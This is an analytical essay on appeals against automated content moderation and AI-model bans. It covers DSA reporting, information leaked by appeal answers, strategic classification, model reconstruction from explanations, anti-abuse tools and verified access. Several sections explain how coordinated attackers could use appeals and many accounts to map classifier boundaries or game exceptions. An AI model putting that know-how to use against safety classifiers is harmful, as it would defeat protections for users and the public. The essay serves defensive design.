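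Reversals can fall without a classifier becoming more accurate. Meta uses an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that it later reverses, as an indicator of accuracy. According to PPC Land, the rate was 7.47% in 2024. Meta reported 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. Its classifiers may have improved, but the rate would also have fallen if fewer people had appealed or reviewers had become stricter. Meta says that some of the items it restored were not errors, and that it does not restore every item removed in error.

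### What outsiders would need from the DSA

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires them to give accuracy, precision and recall for automatic removals by each moderation system, and to describe how they calculated these figures. They must also report how many complaints they upheld or reversed. But they do not have to declare a target in advance, so a platform can report 4% wrongful removals without having missed any target.

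The rules also leave "accuracy" undefined. Wei, Zufall and Jia argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) that it should mean precision and recall, because the share of correct decisions is misleading when violations are rare. If one item in a thousand is a violation, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. They propose estimating recall from samples chosen with the help of a classifier, so reviewers don't have to label huge numbers of harmless posts.

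A platform may instead calculate its accuracy from complaints, as TikTok did in 2023. Reversals then cannot contradict the figure, because the platform used them to calculate it. Readers need to know which method a company used. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy rate of 99.2% without defining it, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether TikTok had improved on the earlier 94% or measured something else.

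For outsiders to run the check, the DSA would have to make platforms publish:

- a precise description of the group of removals, including the rule, country, language, part of the service and dates;
- how many removals the group contains, and how many of them users could appeal;
- how many of those same removals the platform later reversed, and how many reversals rested on new evidence, a changed rule or goodwill;
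- an error budget for that group, with the date on which the platform set it and confirmation that it did not derive the figure from appeals.

Agarwal and colleagues think that the current templates nearly supply the first three and that the budget is the main addition. That seems optimistic, because the templates count complaints by reporting period, and Meta warns that some of the items it restores belong to complaints from earlier reports. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) added up the categories of removed content in Instagram's first four DSA reports and found that they fell short of the published totals, by 71.4 million removals in the first report and about 148,000 in the fourth. The missing removals may all belong to the "other violations" that Instagram included only in its totals, but if so, an outsider cannot tell what they were for.

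Meta's overturn rate is closer to the measure required for the check. It is the share of automated actions in a half-year that Meta had reversed by one month after the period ended. However, it includes restorations for any reason, and the headline figure of 4.1% combines too many kinds of action. For Facebook posts, the rate was higher in all 24 official EU languages, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The headline figure is probably lower because it also includes actions such as account closures, which Facebook carried out automatically more than 100 million times. The overall rate would have met a single 5% budget even though the rate for posts exceeded 5% in every language.

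The main objection to compulsory targets is that platforms would choose very lenient ones. Agarwal and colleagues would require platforms to publish the figure they use internally and to explain any change. A regulator would need access to internal documents to enforce that. Separate targets for every rule and language would also be a burden, and a platform may remove too few posts in a small language to measure precision well. Agarwal and colleagues would therefore require targets only where the numbers are large enough, and would require each platform to state what share of its moderation its targets cover.

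Such a rule would not apply to most bans by AI developers, because the DSA covers only parts of their services. Anthropic could still voluntarily publish an error budget and match each reversal to the ban it overturned.

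## What attackers can learn from appeals

Attackers learn very little from appeals about how a classifier works internally, but they can learn much more about how reviewers apply the written rule, especially if the answers include detailed reasons. Operators can limit what attackers learn, with little harm to honest users, by withholding scores and refusing to rule on edited versions of an item. Long delays and vague reasons hurt honest users far more, and European law restricts both.

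### Measuring the leak

In information theory, the answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information if both answers were equally likely beforehand. An attacker therefore learns at most 1 bit from an appeal that ends in "upheld" or "reversed". If the operator adds one of 16 reason codes, there are 32 (2⁵) possible answers, so each answer reveals at most 5 bits.

Suppose an attacker files five appeals from each of 100 accounts. The most they could learn depends on what the operator puts in each answer:

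| Content of each answer | Most bits per appeal | Most bits from 500 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | 1 | 500 |
| The outcome and one of 16 reason codes | 5 | 2,500 |
| The outcome and the classifier's score to two decimal places | 7.7 | about 3,800 |
| The outcome and yes-or-no results for 50 altered inputs | 51 | 25,500 |

The last row uses Stewart's proposed limit of 50 test queries.

Actual leaks are smaller, because an outcome that the attacker could have predicted reveals less. About one in ten appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in the first half of 2026, and at that rate the outcome of a typical appeal reveals about half a bit. Reviewers' mistakes also reduce the leak. If a reviewer is wrong one time in five, each outcome reveals at most 0.28 bits about the correct decision.

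A classifier with 100 million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, contains 1.6 billion bits, so nobody could reproduce it exactly from 2,500 bits. An attacker might train a rough imitation on the answers, but 500 examples are few for a task as varied as content moderation.

The guidance that reviewers follow is far smaller. Suppose it has 20 unpublished yes-or-no details, such as whether footage without commentary can count as educational. That allows 2²⁰, or about a million, possible versions. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply a standard result called Fano's inequality to attacks on language models, and it works equally well here. Let K be the number of possibilities, I the bits leaked per answer and ε the chance of error that the attacker will accept. The number of answers N must then satisfy:

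N ≥ ((1 − ε) × log₂K − 1) / I

With a million possible versions and a 1% chance of error, the attacker needs at least 19 plain outcomes, or 4 answers that leak 5 bits each. With the unreliable reviewer, the minimum rises to 68. Real attackers would need more, because they cannot design every appeal to rule out half of the remaining versions, but 500 appeals is well above these minimums.

Kaneko and Baldwin rely more on a simpler formula for the number of replies needed, log₂(1/ε) / I. It is a useful guide when each reply is a weak, noisy hint, but it is not a strict minimum. One truthful reply settles a yes-or-no question, while the formula gives seven for a 1% chance of error.

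### What appeals add to direct use

An attacker who can query the classifier freely learns little more from appeals. If each of the 100 accounts sends an AI model 200 requests a day and sees every verdict, the attacker collects 20,000 verdicts daily, compared with 500 appeal decisions in total. On a social network, testing is riskier because removals lead to strikes and bans, so the attacker has more reason to learn whatever they can from each removal.

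Appeals matter more when the user was not told of the original decision. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case* describes how X limited the visibility of posts by a user named Mekić about the EU's proposed rules on child sexual abuse material. Mekić asked X for an explanation. A month later, X replied in general terms that it had automated systems for detecting child exploitation and might restrict the reach of posts, without confirming or denying that it had restricted his. The company's lawyers did not confirm the restriction until January 2024, after X had reversed it following an internal review.

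X's first reply to Mekić gave attackers almost no information, but it was useless to someone who had done nothing wrong. Mekić sued in Amsterdam, and the court sided with him. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objected that the judgment makes sites explain themselves to trolls and in effect outlaws acting against malicious users without their knowledge. This is a loss for defenders, since an attacker who doesn't know about a restriction has no reason to change tactics. But organised groups have more ways to notice a drop in reach than a lone user does, so secrecy is least effective against the attackers it is meant for. Anthropic accepted a similar loss when it made Fable 5's hidden limits visible.

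Appeals also reveal more when reviewers apply a different standard from the classifier's. For example, a classifier might remove every clip of a Nazi rally, while reviewers restore those with an educational purpose. An attacker might learn what reviewers accept as educational from a few appeals, but not from posting another thousand clips, because the classifier would remove them all. A propagandist could then write captions to fit the exception that history teachers depend on.

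### Changing an item to get a better verdict

Researchers study this behaviour as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a two-move game in which the operator publishes a classifier and each person then decides whether to alter their input. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person will alter their input only if the change gets them accepted and takes less than 2 from their payoff.

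Suppose a platform scores posts from 0 to 100 for how harmless they look, and each extra point costs the poster 0.1. Posts that originally score above 50 really are harmless, and the rest are harmful. The table compares two thresholds:

| Original score | Type of post | Platform accepts 50 and above | Platform accepts 70 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Harmful | Rejected | Rejected |
| 40 | Harmful | Accepted after a change costing 1.0 | Rejected |
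| 55 | Harmless | Accepted as it is | Accepted after a change costing 1.5 |
| 75 | Harmless | Accepted as it is | Accepted as it is |

The higher threshold stops the gaming, because every harmful post would need at least 20 extra points, at a cost of at least 2. But people with harmless posts that score between 50 and 70 now have to raise their scores too, at a cost they didn't bear before. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) studies this burden and finds that defending against gaming can make classification less fair.

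A model that ignores gaming, where people change their inputs to get a better decision, can lose most of its advantage over guessing. In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), gaming reduced the accuracy of a model that did not anticipate it from 81% to about 54%, while guessing would score 50%. A model that correctly anticipated gaming reached about 80%.

How hard a change is for someone depends on what they have to give up. Hardt and colleagues, who tested their method on review spam, point out that removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of a spammer's message. The same applies to evidence in appeals. The teacher can easily cite a page for her course that was online before she posted the clip, but an attacker would have had to create one in advance. An operator can safely tell people that it accepts this kind of evidence, because knowing this helps honest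 users more than it helps attackers.

### When secrecy backfires

Hiding the rule is an alternative to raising the threshold, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts, since information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can also increase the classifier's errors.

In the example above, suppose the platform keeps the threshold of 70 secret. A user whose harmless post scores 55 guesses that the threshold is 60, makes changes worth 5 points and is rejected. If she had known the threshold, she would have made a larger change and passed. The platform set a high threshold because it expected people to adapt, but it didn't give them the information they needed to do so.

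Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. They prove that everyone whose result differs between the two cases fails under secrecy and would have passed under openness. It follows that:

price of opacity = share of people wrongly stopped by secrecy − share of people rightly stopped by secrecy

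If secrecy stops 70 honest people and 30 attackers out of every 1,000 users, it raises the error rate by 4 percentage points. If it stops 30 honest people and 70 attackers instead, it lowers the error rate by 4 points.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, simulating applicants' attempts to game the decision rule. Keeping the rule secret lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 even when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, the system rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule.

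These figures do not transfer directly to safety verdicts. Loan applicants prepare their applications, but the doctor with the snakebite patient just asks her question. Secrecy therefore harms her less before the first verdict than after it, when she has to rephrase or appeal. Ghalme and colleagues also count every error equally, but an operator may reasonably accept many wrongful blocks to stop one set of weapon instructions.

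More recent work also supports openness when the rules change over time. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who cannot see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. The operator can make on the order of 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would with an open rule, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how slowly people forget. For γ = 0.9, that is about ten times as many. This is a worst-case result, but acting on outdated rules is familiar behaviour. A doctor who learned in June that Fable 5 blocked biology questions might not ask one in September, after Anthropic had relaxed the rule, unless somebody told her about the change.

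By contrast, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, find that partial secrecy can work better than full disclosure or full secrecy. In their model, the operator announces several possible classifiers and privately chooses one. On artificial data designed to suit the method, accuracy was 88.4% with full disclosure, 94.5% with two candidates and 99.2% with three. In their theory, hiding only the threshold helps less, because it has the same effect as making changes harder and cannot raise the best accuracy the operator could achieve.

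The result depends on Hikri and Rosenfeld's assumption that nobody changes an input unless the change would work under every candidate classifier. An attacker with 100 accounts can risk changes that would work under only some candidates, and can also use appeals to find out which classifier is in use. Identifying one of three candidates takes 1.6 bits, so two well-chosen appeals with yes-or-no outcomes might be enough. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) models this process, with each decision people report updating their beliefs about which classifier is in use. As reports accumulate, the advantage of secrecy can disappear.

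Honest users rarely pool their results in this way. In the loan data, applicants with few contacts had fewer decisions to learn from, and secrecy harmed them more. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes a similar result from earlier work, in which groups that saw decisions only about people like themselves received unfair outcomes. A coordinated attacker, unlike an isolated user, has hundreds of results to compare.

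### Explanations that give away the model

Some explanations reveal far more than a reason code does. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies gradients, which show how much the score would change if each feature of the input changed slightly. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, the gradient is the list of weights, so one explanation reveals the whole model. With 1,000 features and 8 bits for each weight, that explanation contains 8,000 bits, more than three times as many as 500 appeals with reason codes.

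More complex models take more queries to reconstruct. For a network with one hidden layer of h units, Milli and colleagues prove that the number of gradients needed grows roughly as h × log h, however many features the input has. With ordinary outputs, the number of queries needed also grows with the number of features. On images of handwritten digits, a copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only a label.

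Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe. The danger depends on what the explanation reveals and what the attacker already knows. "What if" explanations, which describe a similar input that would have received the opposite verdict, are risky because they point directly to the boundary between verdicts. In one study, an attacker used them to build a copy of the model that, after 1,000 queries, agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

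These studies strongly support withholding numerical explanations, but they give much less reason to withhold a sentence written by a reviewer. A sentence such as "The clip shows a rally and has no commentary" reveals no weights or boundary points. Oksuz and colleagues also note that most of the evidence comes from images and tables of data, with very little on text or language models.

Explanations can also endanger honest appellants. Several of the reviewed attacks reconstruct someone's private input from a shared or stolen explanation. An operator that stores detailed explanations should protect them as carefully as the posts or conversations they describe.

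Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a past decision from "recourse", which means learning what to change so that a future decision goes the other way. Contesting often depends on features that should not have mattered, such as race, while recourse depends on features that the person can change. They want people to be able to ask a limited number of "what if" questions, and acknowledge the risks of reconstruction and gaming. A platform could use this distinction to reduce those risks by letting users ask whether it would have treated the same post differently if it had come from an account in another country, but not whether a different caption would have passed. The teacher might still want to know about the caption, and she would have to rely on published guidance.

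### Limiting what an answer reveals

Any limit on the reasons a platform gives users has to satisfy the DSA's requirement that they be clear and specific. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint about YouTube that a standard reply that refers only generally to the terms of service is inadequate. It says the platform must tailor the reasons to the case and identify the disputed aspect of the content. This is an advocate's reading, but the wording of Article 17 supports it.

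A platform can tell users which rule it applied without giving them the score. A score lets an attacker see whether each small change brings an item closer to passing, which a plain refusal does not. Honest users lose little without the score, because they can't check it anyway. But citing the rule alone would probably fail GFF's test, because the teacher needs to know that the reviewer objected to the rally footage and found no sign of an educational purpose. If the platform chooses from eight such reasons, naming one gives an attacker at most 3 more bits of information.

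The platform can reduce even this leak by publishing its exceptions. An answer to an appeal that applies a published exception in the obvious way reveals almost nothing new. Attackers can read the published exceptions too, but publishing them also informs honest users who would never have appealed.

**Platforms can limit appeals to the original item.** If appellants can submit an edited version and ask whether it would pass, each appeal lets them test an input of their choice without risking another removal. Under this limit, they have to post the new version and take that risk. Sellers who have corrected a listing would have to submit it again, which is a nuisance but not a serious loss. The limit fits the DSA, since a complaint concerns a decision the platform has already made. It must not exclude evidence about the original item, such as the teacher's course page.

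Delaying answers or releasing them in batches slows an attacker who uses each answer to choose the next test. An attacker with one account who is looking for a hidden cut-off among 1,024 possible values needs ten appeals in sequence, which takes ten weeks if the platform releases answers weekly. With 100 accounts filing at once, each batch narrows the range about a hundredfold, so the search takes only two weeks.

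Delaying appeal decisions would make honest users wait as long as attackers, and a news clip restored after a week may be worthless. The DSA also requires platforms to handle appeals in a timely manner and restore content without undue delay. A platform could restore items immediately and delay only the rejections, but attackers would soon learn that silence meant rejection. Delaying every answer by a few hours would be easier to defend legally, but gives little protection.

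Reviewers disagree, so a second appeal about the same item may succeed by luck. If each independent review has a 10% chance of restoring a harmful post, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five reviews will restore it. Repeated answers also help an attacker distinguish the real rule from one reviewer's mistake. Allowing only one appeal per verdict, unless the user has new evidence, removes most of this advantage. An honest user whose reviewer was careless loses a second chance inside the company, but in the EU can still take the dispute to an out-of-court body.

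Article 20 does not mention second complaints about the same decision, so a platform can probably refuse one that adds nothing new. It has much less freedom to limit complaints about different decisions. Such limits would also do little against a group, because attackers can spread queries over many identities, as Oksuz and colleagues point out. The limits are more useful when the platform can link those identities, for instance through identity checks.

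**Detecting near-identical appeals.** An attacker mapping the boundary between allowed and blocked content tends to submit many versions of an item with small, systematic differences. If a platform recognises 40 such versions and makes one decision for all of them, the attacker learns at most 1 bit from the outcome instead of up to 40. Similar wording in the appeals is a much weaker sign of an attack, since honest users also copy templates from campaign groups or ask the same AI model to write for them.

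Similar items can deserve different verdicts. Many teachers may post the same rally clip, and a propagandist may post it with a caption that praises the speaker. A single decision for the whole group would be wrong for someone, and its reasons would hardly be tailored to each case. Appeals over matching items should therefore go to one experienced reviewer, who can see the pattern but still has to decide whether each caption changes the verdict.

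## Limiting abuse without shutting out honest users

When few of the people appealing are attackers, an operator that restricts everyone who looks suspicious will shut out more honest people than attackers. Reviewing suspicious appeals more closely usually does less damage, although refusing them can be right if a single wrong reversal could do great harm. Platforms in the EU publish how often they suspend people for misusing appeals, but not how many of those people were attackers.

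### Who loses the right to appeal

Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to suspend people who frequently file manifestly unfounded complaints. Google reported very different measures across its own services in the first half of 2025:

| Service | What Google did about unfounded complaints |
|---|---|
| Shopping | Suspended 40,355 users from complaining |
| Advertisements on YouTube | Left 114,362 appeals unprocessed |
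| Advertisements on Shopping, Maps and Play | Left 19,607 appeals unprocessed |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | Did not restrict complaints |
| Maps and Play, excluding advertisements | Did not accept repeat complaints, so had nobody to suspend |

For the second half of the year, Maynard counted 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints on all very large platforms, of which 1,516,915 were at YouTube. YouTube's figure for the first half was zero, and at least part of the increase is more likely to come from a change in what Google counted than from a real rise in suspensions.

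Google's earlier report counted users for Shopping but individual appeals for advertising. Since July 2025, the European Commission's reporting template has had one row for suspensions over unfounded complaints and none for unprocessed appeals. Google therefore had to either omit the advertising appeals or enter them as suspensions. If it entered them, they would be part of Maynard's figure for YouTube, which includes advertising.

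The size of the number also suggests that it counts appeals, not people. Google rejected about 6.3 million complaints about YouTube in that half-year. If it had suspended 1.52 million different people, they would have averaged at most about four of those rejected complaints each. That seems low, because the DSA allows a suspension only after frequent misuse and a warning. This isn't conclusive, since some of their complaints may date from earlier months and Google may not have counted those it closed unread.

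A change of unit would explain why YouTube's entry went from "not applicable" to a number, but not why the number is so large. The 1.52 million figure is 13 times the 114,362 advertising appeals, while complaints about YouTube and its advertisements only tripled. Google may have received far more junk or widened its definition of it. The template has an optional column where a company can explain its figures. Regulators and platforms were still discussing data quality and inconsistent reporting on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

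Platforms rarely suspend people for filing bad reports about others. Maynard found only 438 such suspensions, compared with 137,389 over complaints, even excluding YouTube. The volume of reports doesn't explain the gap. In early 2025, Google's platforms received about four times as many complaints as legal notices, but Google suspended about 600 times as many people over complaints (40,358, compared with 67).

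Misuse can be common even when suspensions are rare. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) warns that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit copyright and DSA procedures. A false report can take down someone else's post, whereas a junk appeal mostly wastes a reviewer's time, so a platform that polices appeals much more strictly than reports protects its staff better than its users.

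Nobody outside the companies can estimate how many suspensions were mistakes, because the template has no row for suspensions that a platform later lifted. Audits don't provide this information either. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists no outstanding recommendation on Article 23 for the year to May 2025, but it omits problems that Google fixed during the audit.

### Unfounded appeals from honest people

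People often file invalid appeals without meaning any harm. In one set of figures for Tumblr, Automattic classed 159 of 161 appeals from people who had reported content as invalid. These typically contained a new report or a new appeal instead of disputing a past decision, so the senders had probably found the website confusing and used the wrong form. A rule that suspended people for invalid appeals would have punished them for that mistake.

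Tumblr's users also filed 7,656 appeals about their own content or accounts, and 1,441 of them (19%) were duplicates. An honest user who has heard nothing for a week may well appeal again, and an attacker may do so in the hope of a more lenient reviewer. Merging duplicates into one case deals with both, so the operator doesn't have to tell them apart.

Poor explanations produce bad appeals too. GFF, the civil rights organisation, says in its complaint about YouTube that users often cannot tell why the platform acted and so can do little to contest a mistake. Suppose the history teacher whose rally clip disappeared receives only a link to the terms of service. She might write "I have done nothing wrong, please check again", which a reviewer could easily take for junk. An operator that explains little will see more appeals that look unfounded, and may conclude that it needs to suspend more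 people.

### When a filter catches mostly honest people

Suppose 1,000 people appeal and 20 of them are attackers. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly restricts 5% of the honest users would restrict 18 attackers and 49 honest users, so only 27% of the people it restricts would be attackers.

A classifier's precision falls for the same reason when violations are rare. If the operator wanted nine in ten restricted people to be attackers, while still catching 18 attackers, it could restrict only two honest people. That requires a false positive rate of about 0.2%, one twenty-fifth of the rate in the example.

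The result depends heavily on how many of the appellants are attackers. During an organised flood, 200 of the 1,000 might be hostile. The same filter would then restrict 180 attackers and 40 honest people, so 82% of its restrictions would be correct. An operator could reasonably switch the filter on during an attack and off afterwards, when a larger share of its restrictions would fall on honest people.

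An honest person who files many appeals has a greater than 5% risk of being wrongly restricted. If the filter checks each appeal separately and its errors are independent, someone who appeals ten times has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful restriction. The people who appeal most often include those whose posts the classifier most often mislabels.

Operators can also respond to a growing queue by hiring. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) says the Centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and more than doubled its review team in recent months to keep up. Where its reviewers could see the content, they overturned about three-quarters of platforms' decisions. Ordinary appeals would not succeed at the same rate, because people who go to an outside body are unusually determined and some belong to campaign groups.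 Even so, a fast-growing queue can contain many valid appeals.

### What each tool stops and whom it burdens

Operators have several ways to discourage abuse, and each affects a different group of honest users:

| Tool | Abuse it reduces | Honest people it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| One appeal per decision | Repeating an appeal until a reviewer gives in | People whose first reviewer was careless |
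| A cap on appeals per account | Floods from a few accounts | Sellers and prolific posters whom the classifier often misreads |
| Deposits or fees | Large floods of worthless appeals | People with little money or no bank card |
| Proof of identity | One person running many accounts | People who need anonymity or lack documents |
| Account history | Accounts created for the attack | New users and people with wrongful strikes |
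| Warnings | Confused or careless filing | Few, if the warning gives reasons |
| Slower queues | Tests that depend on quick answers | People whose news or advertisements lose value with time |

Limiting appeals to one per decision means the operator doesn't have to judge anyone's character. Maps and Play apply their ban on repeat complaints to everyone. A cap on appeals per account is cruder, because ten appeals in a month may be abuse from someone who has posted ten times but normal for a shop with 5,000 listings.

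The DSA requires platforms' own complaint systems to be free, but an AI developer handling appeals over private chats could charge a deposit and return it to people who win. Let p be the chance of winning, V the value of winning to the appellant, and d the deposit. An appeal is worth filing if:

p × V > (1 − p) × d

Suppose users pay a €5 deposit that they lose if their appeal fails. Someone who values a deleted conversation at €5 and has a 40% chance of winning would expect to gain €2 and lose €3, so she doesn't appeal. A fraudster who could earn €500 from a restored account and has a 10% chance would expect to gain €50 and lose €4.50. The deposit would have to exceed €55 to deter him, and a deposit that large would deter nearly every honest user. Deposits work much better against floods of appeals, since 10,000 hopeless appeals would cost an attacker €50,000.

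Longer appeal forms require more of people's time instead of a fee. The *AppealMod* experiment on Reddit is good evidence that requiring a little effort can filter out weak appeals. A similar number of appeals still succeeded, but that doesn't prove that the same kinds of people won them. Attackers can also use AI to fill in the forms, while honest users have to do it by hand.

Operators have a motive to overdo this kind of friction, because every abandoned appeal saves them money. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* accuses platforms of designing lengthy reporting forms to discourage people from reporting illegal content. EU DisinfoLab is an advocacy group, and intent is hard to prove from the outside. Still, Meta agreed to shorten the route to its reporting form only under pressure from the European Commission. A useful test is whether a step gives the reviewer information.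 By that test, an operator can justify asking the teacher what her clip was for, but not making her click through ten menus.

Account history can compound earlier errors. A classifier might wrongly remove three of the teacher's posts, for example, and she might not bother to appeal. If she later appeals another removal, that appeal could go to the back of the queue because her three strikes make her look like a repeat offender. An operator can reduce this effect by counting only strikes that a human has reviewed when deciding how much to trust an appeal.

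Warnings do little harm to honest users, provided those users can respond to them. Google typically sends a written warning to people who repeatedly file unfounded legal notices. If they continue, it closes their requests unread and sends automatic replies for up to six months. They can contest the suspension by writing a letter to Google's legal department, although the service itself is online.

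### Anonymity, shared devices and smaller languages

Proof of identity makes it harder for one attacker to appeal from 40 accounts. It is also hardest on people with good reason to hide their names, such as activists in hostile countries, sex workers or someone avoiding a violent former partner. They have to either give up the appeal or show a passport and trust the operator to keep the document safe. A real name can also be mistaken for a fake one, as happened to the Native Americans whom Facebook suspended under its "real name" policy.

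Often the operator only needs to know that the appellant controls the account. Anthropic requires banned users to log in before they appeal, which establishes this without asking for a passport. Logging in doesn't show that 40 accounts belong to 40 people, so an operator might keep identity checks for cases where it has other evidence of a coordinated attack.

A shared device or network address is weak evidence by itself that accounts belong to the same person. Several hundred people may use the computers in one public library, and a family may share a single phone. If six library visitors appeal in the same week, an automated system might treat them as one persistent complainant. The evidence is stronger if the six accounts also posted near-identical scam advertisements. An operator that requires both signals will miss some attackers who vary their material, but it will not penalize the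 library's other visitors.

People who write in smaller languages face a shortage of reviewers even without anti-abuse tools. Google reported that in the first half of 2025, Shopping had 768 people available to review content in English and none in seven official EU languages, including Bulgarian and Lithuanian. YouTube had three reviewers for Irish and none for Maltese, compared with 3,198 for English, although the English figure includes engineers and managers. Google sometimes uses translation tools, which help with plain statements but may lose the irony or slang that a dispute is about.

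Machine translation can also make honest people look coordinated, since appeals translated by the same tool tend to use similar phrases. A slower queue also causes longer delays in languages with few reviewers. On Facebook, the share of automated actions on posts that Meta later reversed was highest in Maltese. That result comes from another company, but it suggests that people may need appeals most in languages with the fewest reviewers.

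An average error rate can hide differences between groups. Of the 980 honest appellants in the earlier example, suppose 900 write in widely spoken languages and the filter wrongly restricts 4% of them, or 36 people. The other 80 write in smaller languages, and the filter wrongly restricts 16% of them, or about 13 people. The overall rate is 5%, but people in the second group are four times as likely to be wrongly restricted.

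The operator can check for this by having reviewers who know each language re-examine a sample of the restricted appeals written in it. Outsiders mostly can't check. When Trujillo and colleagues examined the accuracy figures that eight social media platforms published for their automated moderation, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language. Those figures concern moderation of posts, and the templates don't require similar figures for filters on appeals.

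### Deciding about the person once

Verified access relaxes an AI model's safeguards for people or organisations that have proved who they are and what their work is. It replaces many disputes about individual requests with one decision about the user. For example, a team of 50 security researchers who each have ten requests wrongly blocked per month could make one application instead of up to 6,000 appeals a year.

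Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. At its launch in February 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme let individuals verify their identity and companies request access for a whole team.

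A hospital can confirm that the snakebite doctor works there, which is better evidence than an ordinary appeal provides. A reviewer who reads only her message cannot tell her from an attacker who copied it. She also gets her answer when the patient needs it, whereas even a successful appeal would probably come too late.

The disadvantage of approving users is that one mistake can do much more harm. A reviewer who wrongly reverses a block gives an attacker one answer, but an attacker who gains approval or takes over an approved account can ask hundreds of questions before anybody notices. The operator therefore still has to monitor approved users, limit their access to the field they work in and keep some requests blocked for everyone.

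Programmes for organisations also favour people with a recognised employer. The doctor's hospital could apply for Mythos, but a freelance security researcher or a retired biologist may have no organisation to apply for them. Letting people apply individually helps the freelancer, but a passport confirms only their identity. As evidence of an applicant's work, the operator might accept a professional licence, published research, a record of responsibly reported software flaws or a reference from someone it has already approved. Requiring a well-known employer would be simpler, but would exclude many of the people who most need an alternative to repeated appeals.

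A refused applicant also needs a way to appeal. European law will seldom provide one for a private AI service, so applicants will usually depend on what the operator chooses to offer. At a minimum, the operator could say which requirement the applicant failed to meet, accept another form of proof and give the case to a different reviewer.

The operator can be more open about why it rejected an application than about why it blocked a request. The explanation "We could not confirm your employment with the hospital" reveals nothing to an attacker about how the classifier works. It might help a forger improve the next application, but the operator can contact the hospital directly instead of relying on a document. The reviewer has more reason to be brief if the applicant's identity is clear but the proposed work seems too dangerous.

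A rejected application should not count as evidence of hostility in later appeals. The doctor's application may have failed because her clinic has no website. She should still be able to contest a block on an ordinary medical question, and the reviewer should judge that question as if she had never applied. Otherwise applying would be risky, and cautious people would avoid a programme intended for them.

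### Matching scrutiny to the possible harm

How hard an operator should examine an appeal depends on two costs. A wrong reversal restores something harmful, and a wrong refusal leaves an innocent person with the original verdict. Let q be the chance that the item is harmful after the reviewer has seen the evidence, H the cost of a wrong reversal and W the cost of a wrong refusal. The operator should reverse the verdict if:

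q × H < (1 − q) × W

If wrongly reversing a decision and wrongly upholding it are equally bad, the reviewer should reverse whenever the item is more likely harmless than harmful. If a wrong reversal is nine times as bad, the reviewer should reverse only when the chance that the item is harmful is below 10%. An extra check is worth making if it reduces the expected harm from these errors by more than the burden it adds, including the delay to honest users.

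The earlier example with 1,000 appellants and 20 attackers can show how this works. Assume that the honest people's items are all harmless and the attackers' are all harmful. Count each wrong refusal as a cost of 1. The operator has three options:

- It can grant every appeal, which produces 20 wrong reversals.
- It can refuse the 67 appeals that the filter flags and grant the rest, which produces two wrong reversals and 49 wrong refusals.
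- It can have a specialist examine the 67 flagged appeals at a cost of 0.2 each. Suppose the specialist recognises 17 of the 18 attackers and wrongly refuses two honest people. With the two attackers that the filter missed, there are three wrong reversals.

The total cost depends on how bad a wrong reversal is compared with a wrong refusal:

| Cost of one wrong reversal | Grant everything | Refuse flagged appeals | Examine flagged appeals |
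|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 100 | 59 | 30.4 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 249 | 315.4 |

The first row might describe a dispute over whether a creator can earn advertising money from a harmless but tasteless video. Granting every appeal works best there, and the extra check wastes effort. The second might describe the rally clips, where wrongly granting an appeal restores propaganda, but wrongly refusing one removes a history lesson. A specialist is well worth paying for in this case. The third might describe a request for help with a dangerous pathogen, where the harm from the one additional attacker the specialist lets through outweighs the benefit to all the honest people the specialist helps.

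With these numbers, examination is the best option when a wrong reversal is between about 0.9 and 33.6 times as bad as a wrong refusal. This range would change if the specialist were better or attackers were more common, so an operator would have to measure both for its own appeals.

Verified access helps most in the third case. If 40 of the 49 honest people the filter would refuse had already verified their identity, the loss from refusing flagged appeals would fall from 249 to 209, not counting the cost of running the programme or the harm from approving the wrong person. The operator would still treat unverified users strictly but would turn away fewer honest people.

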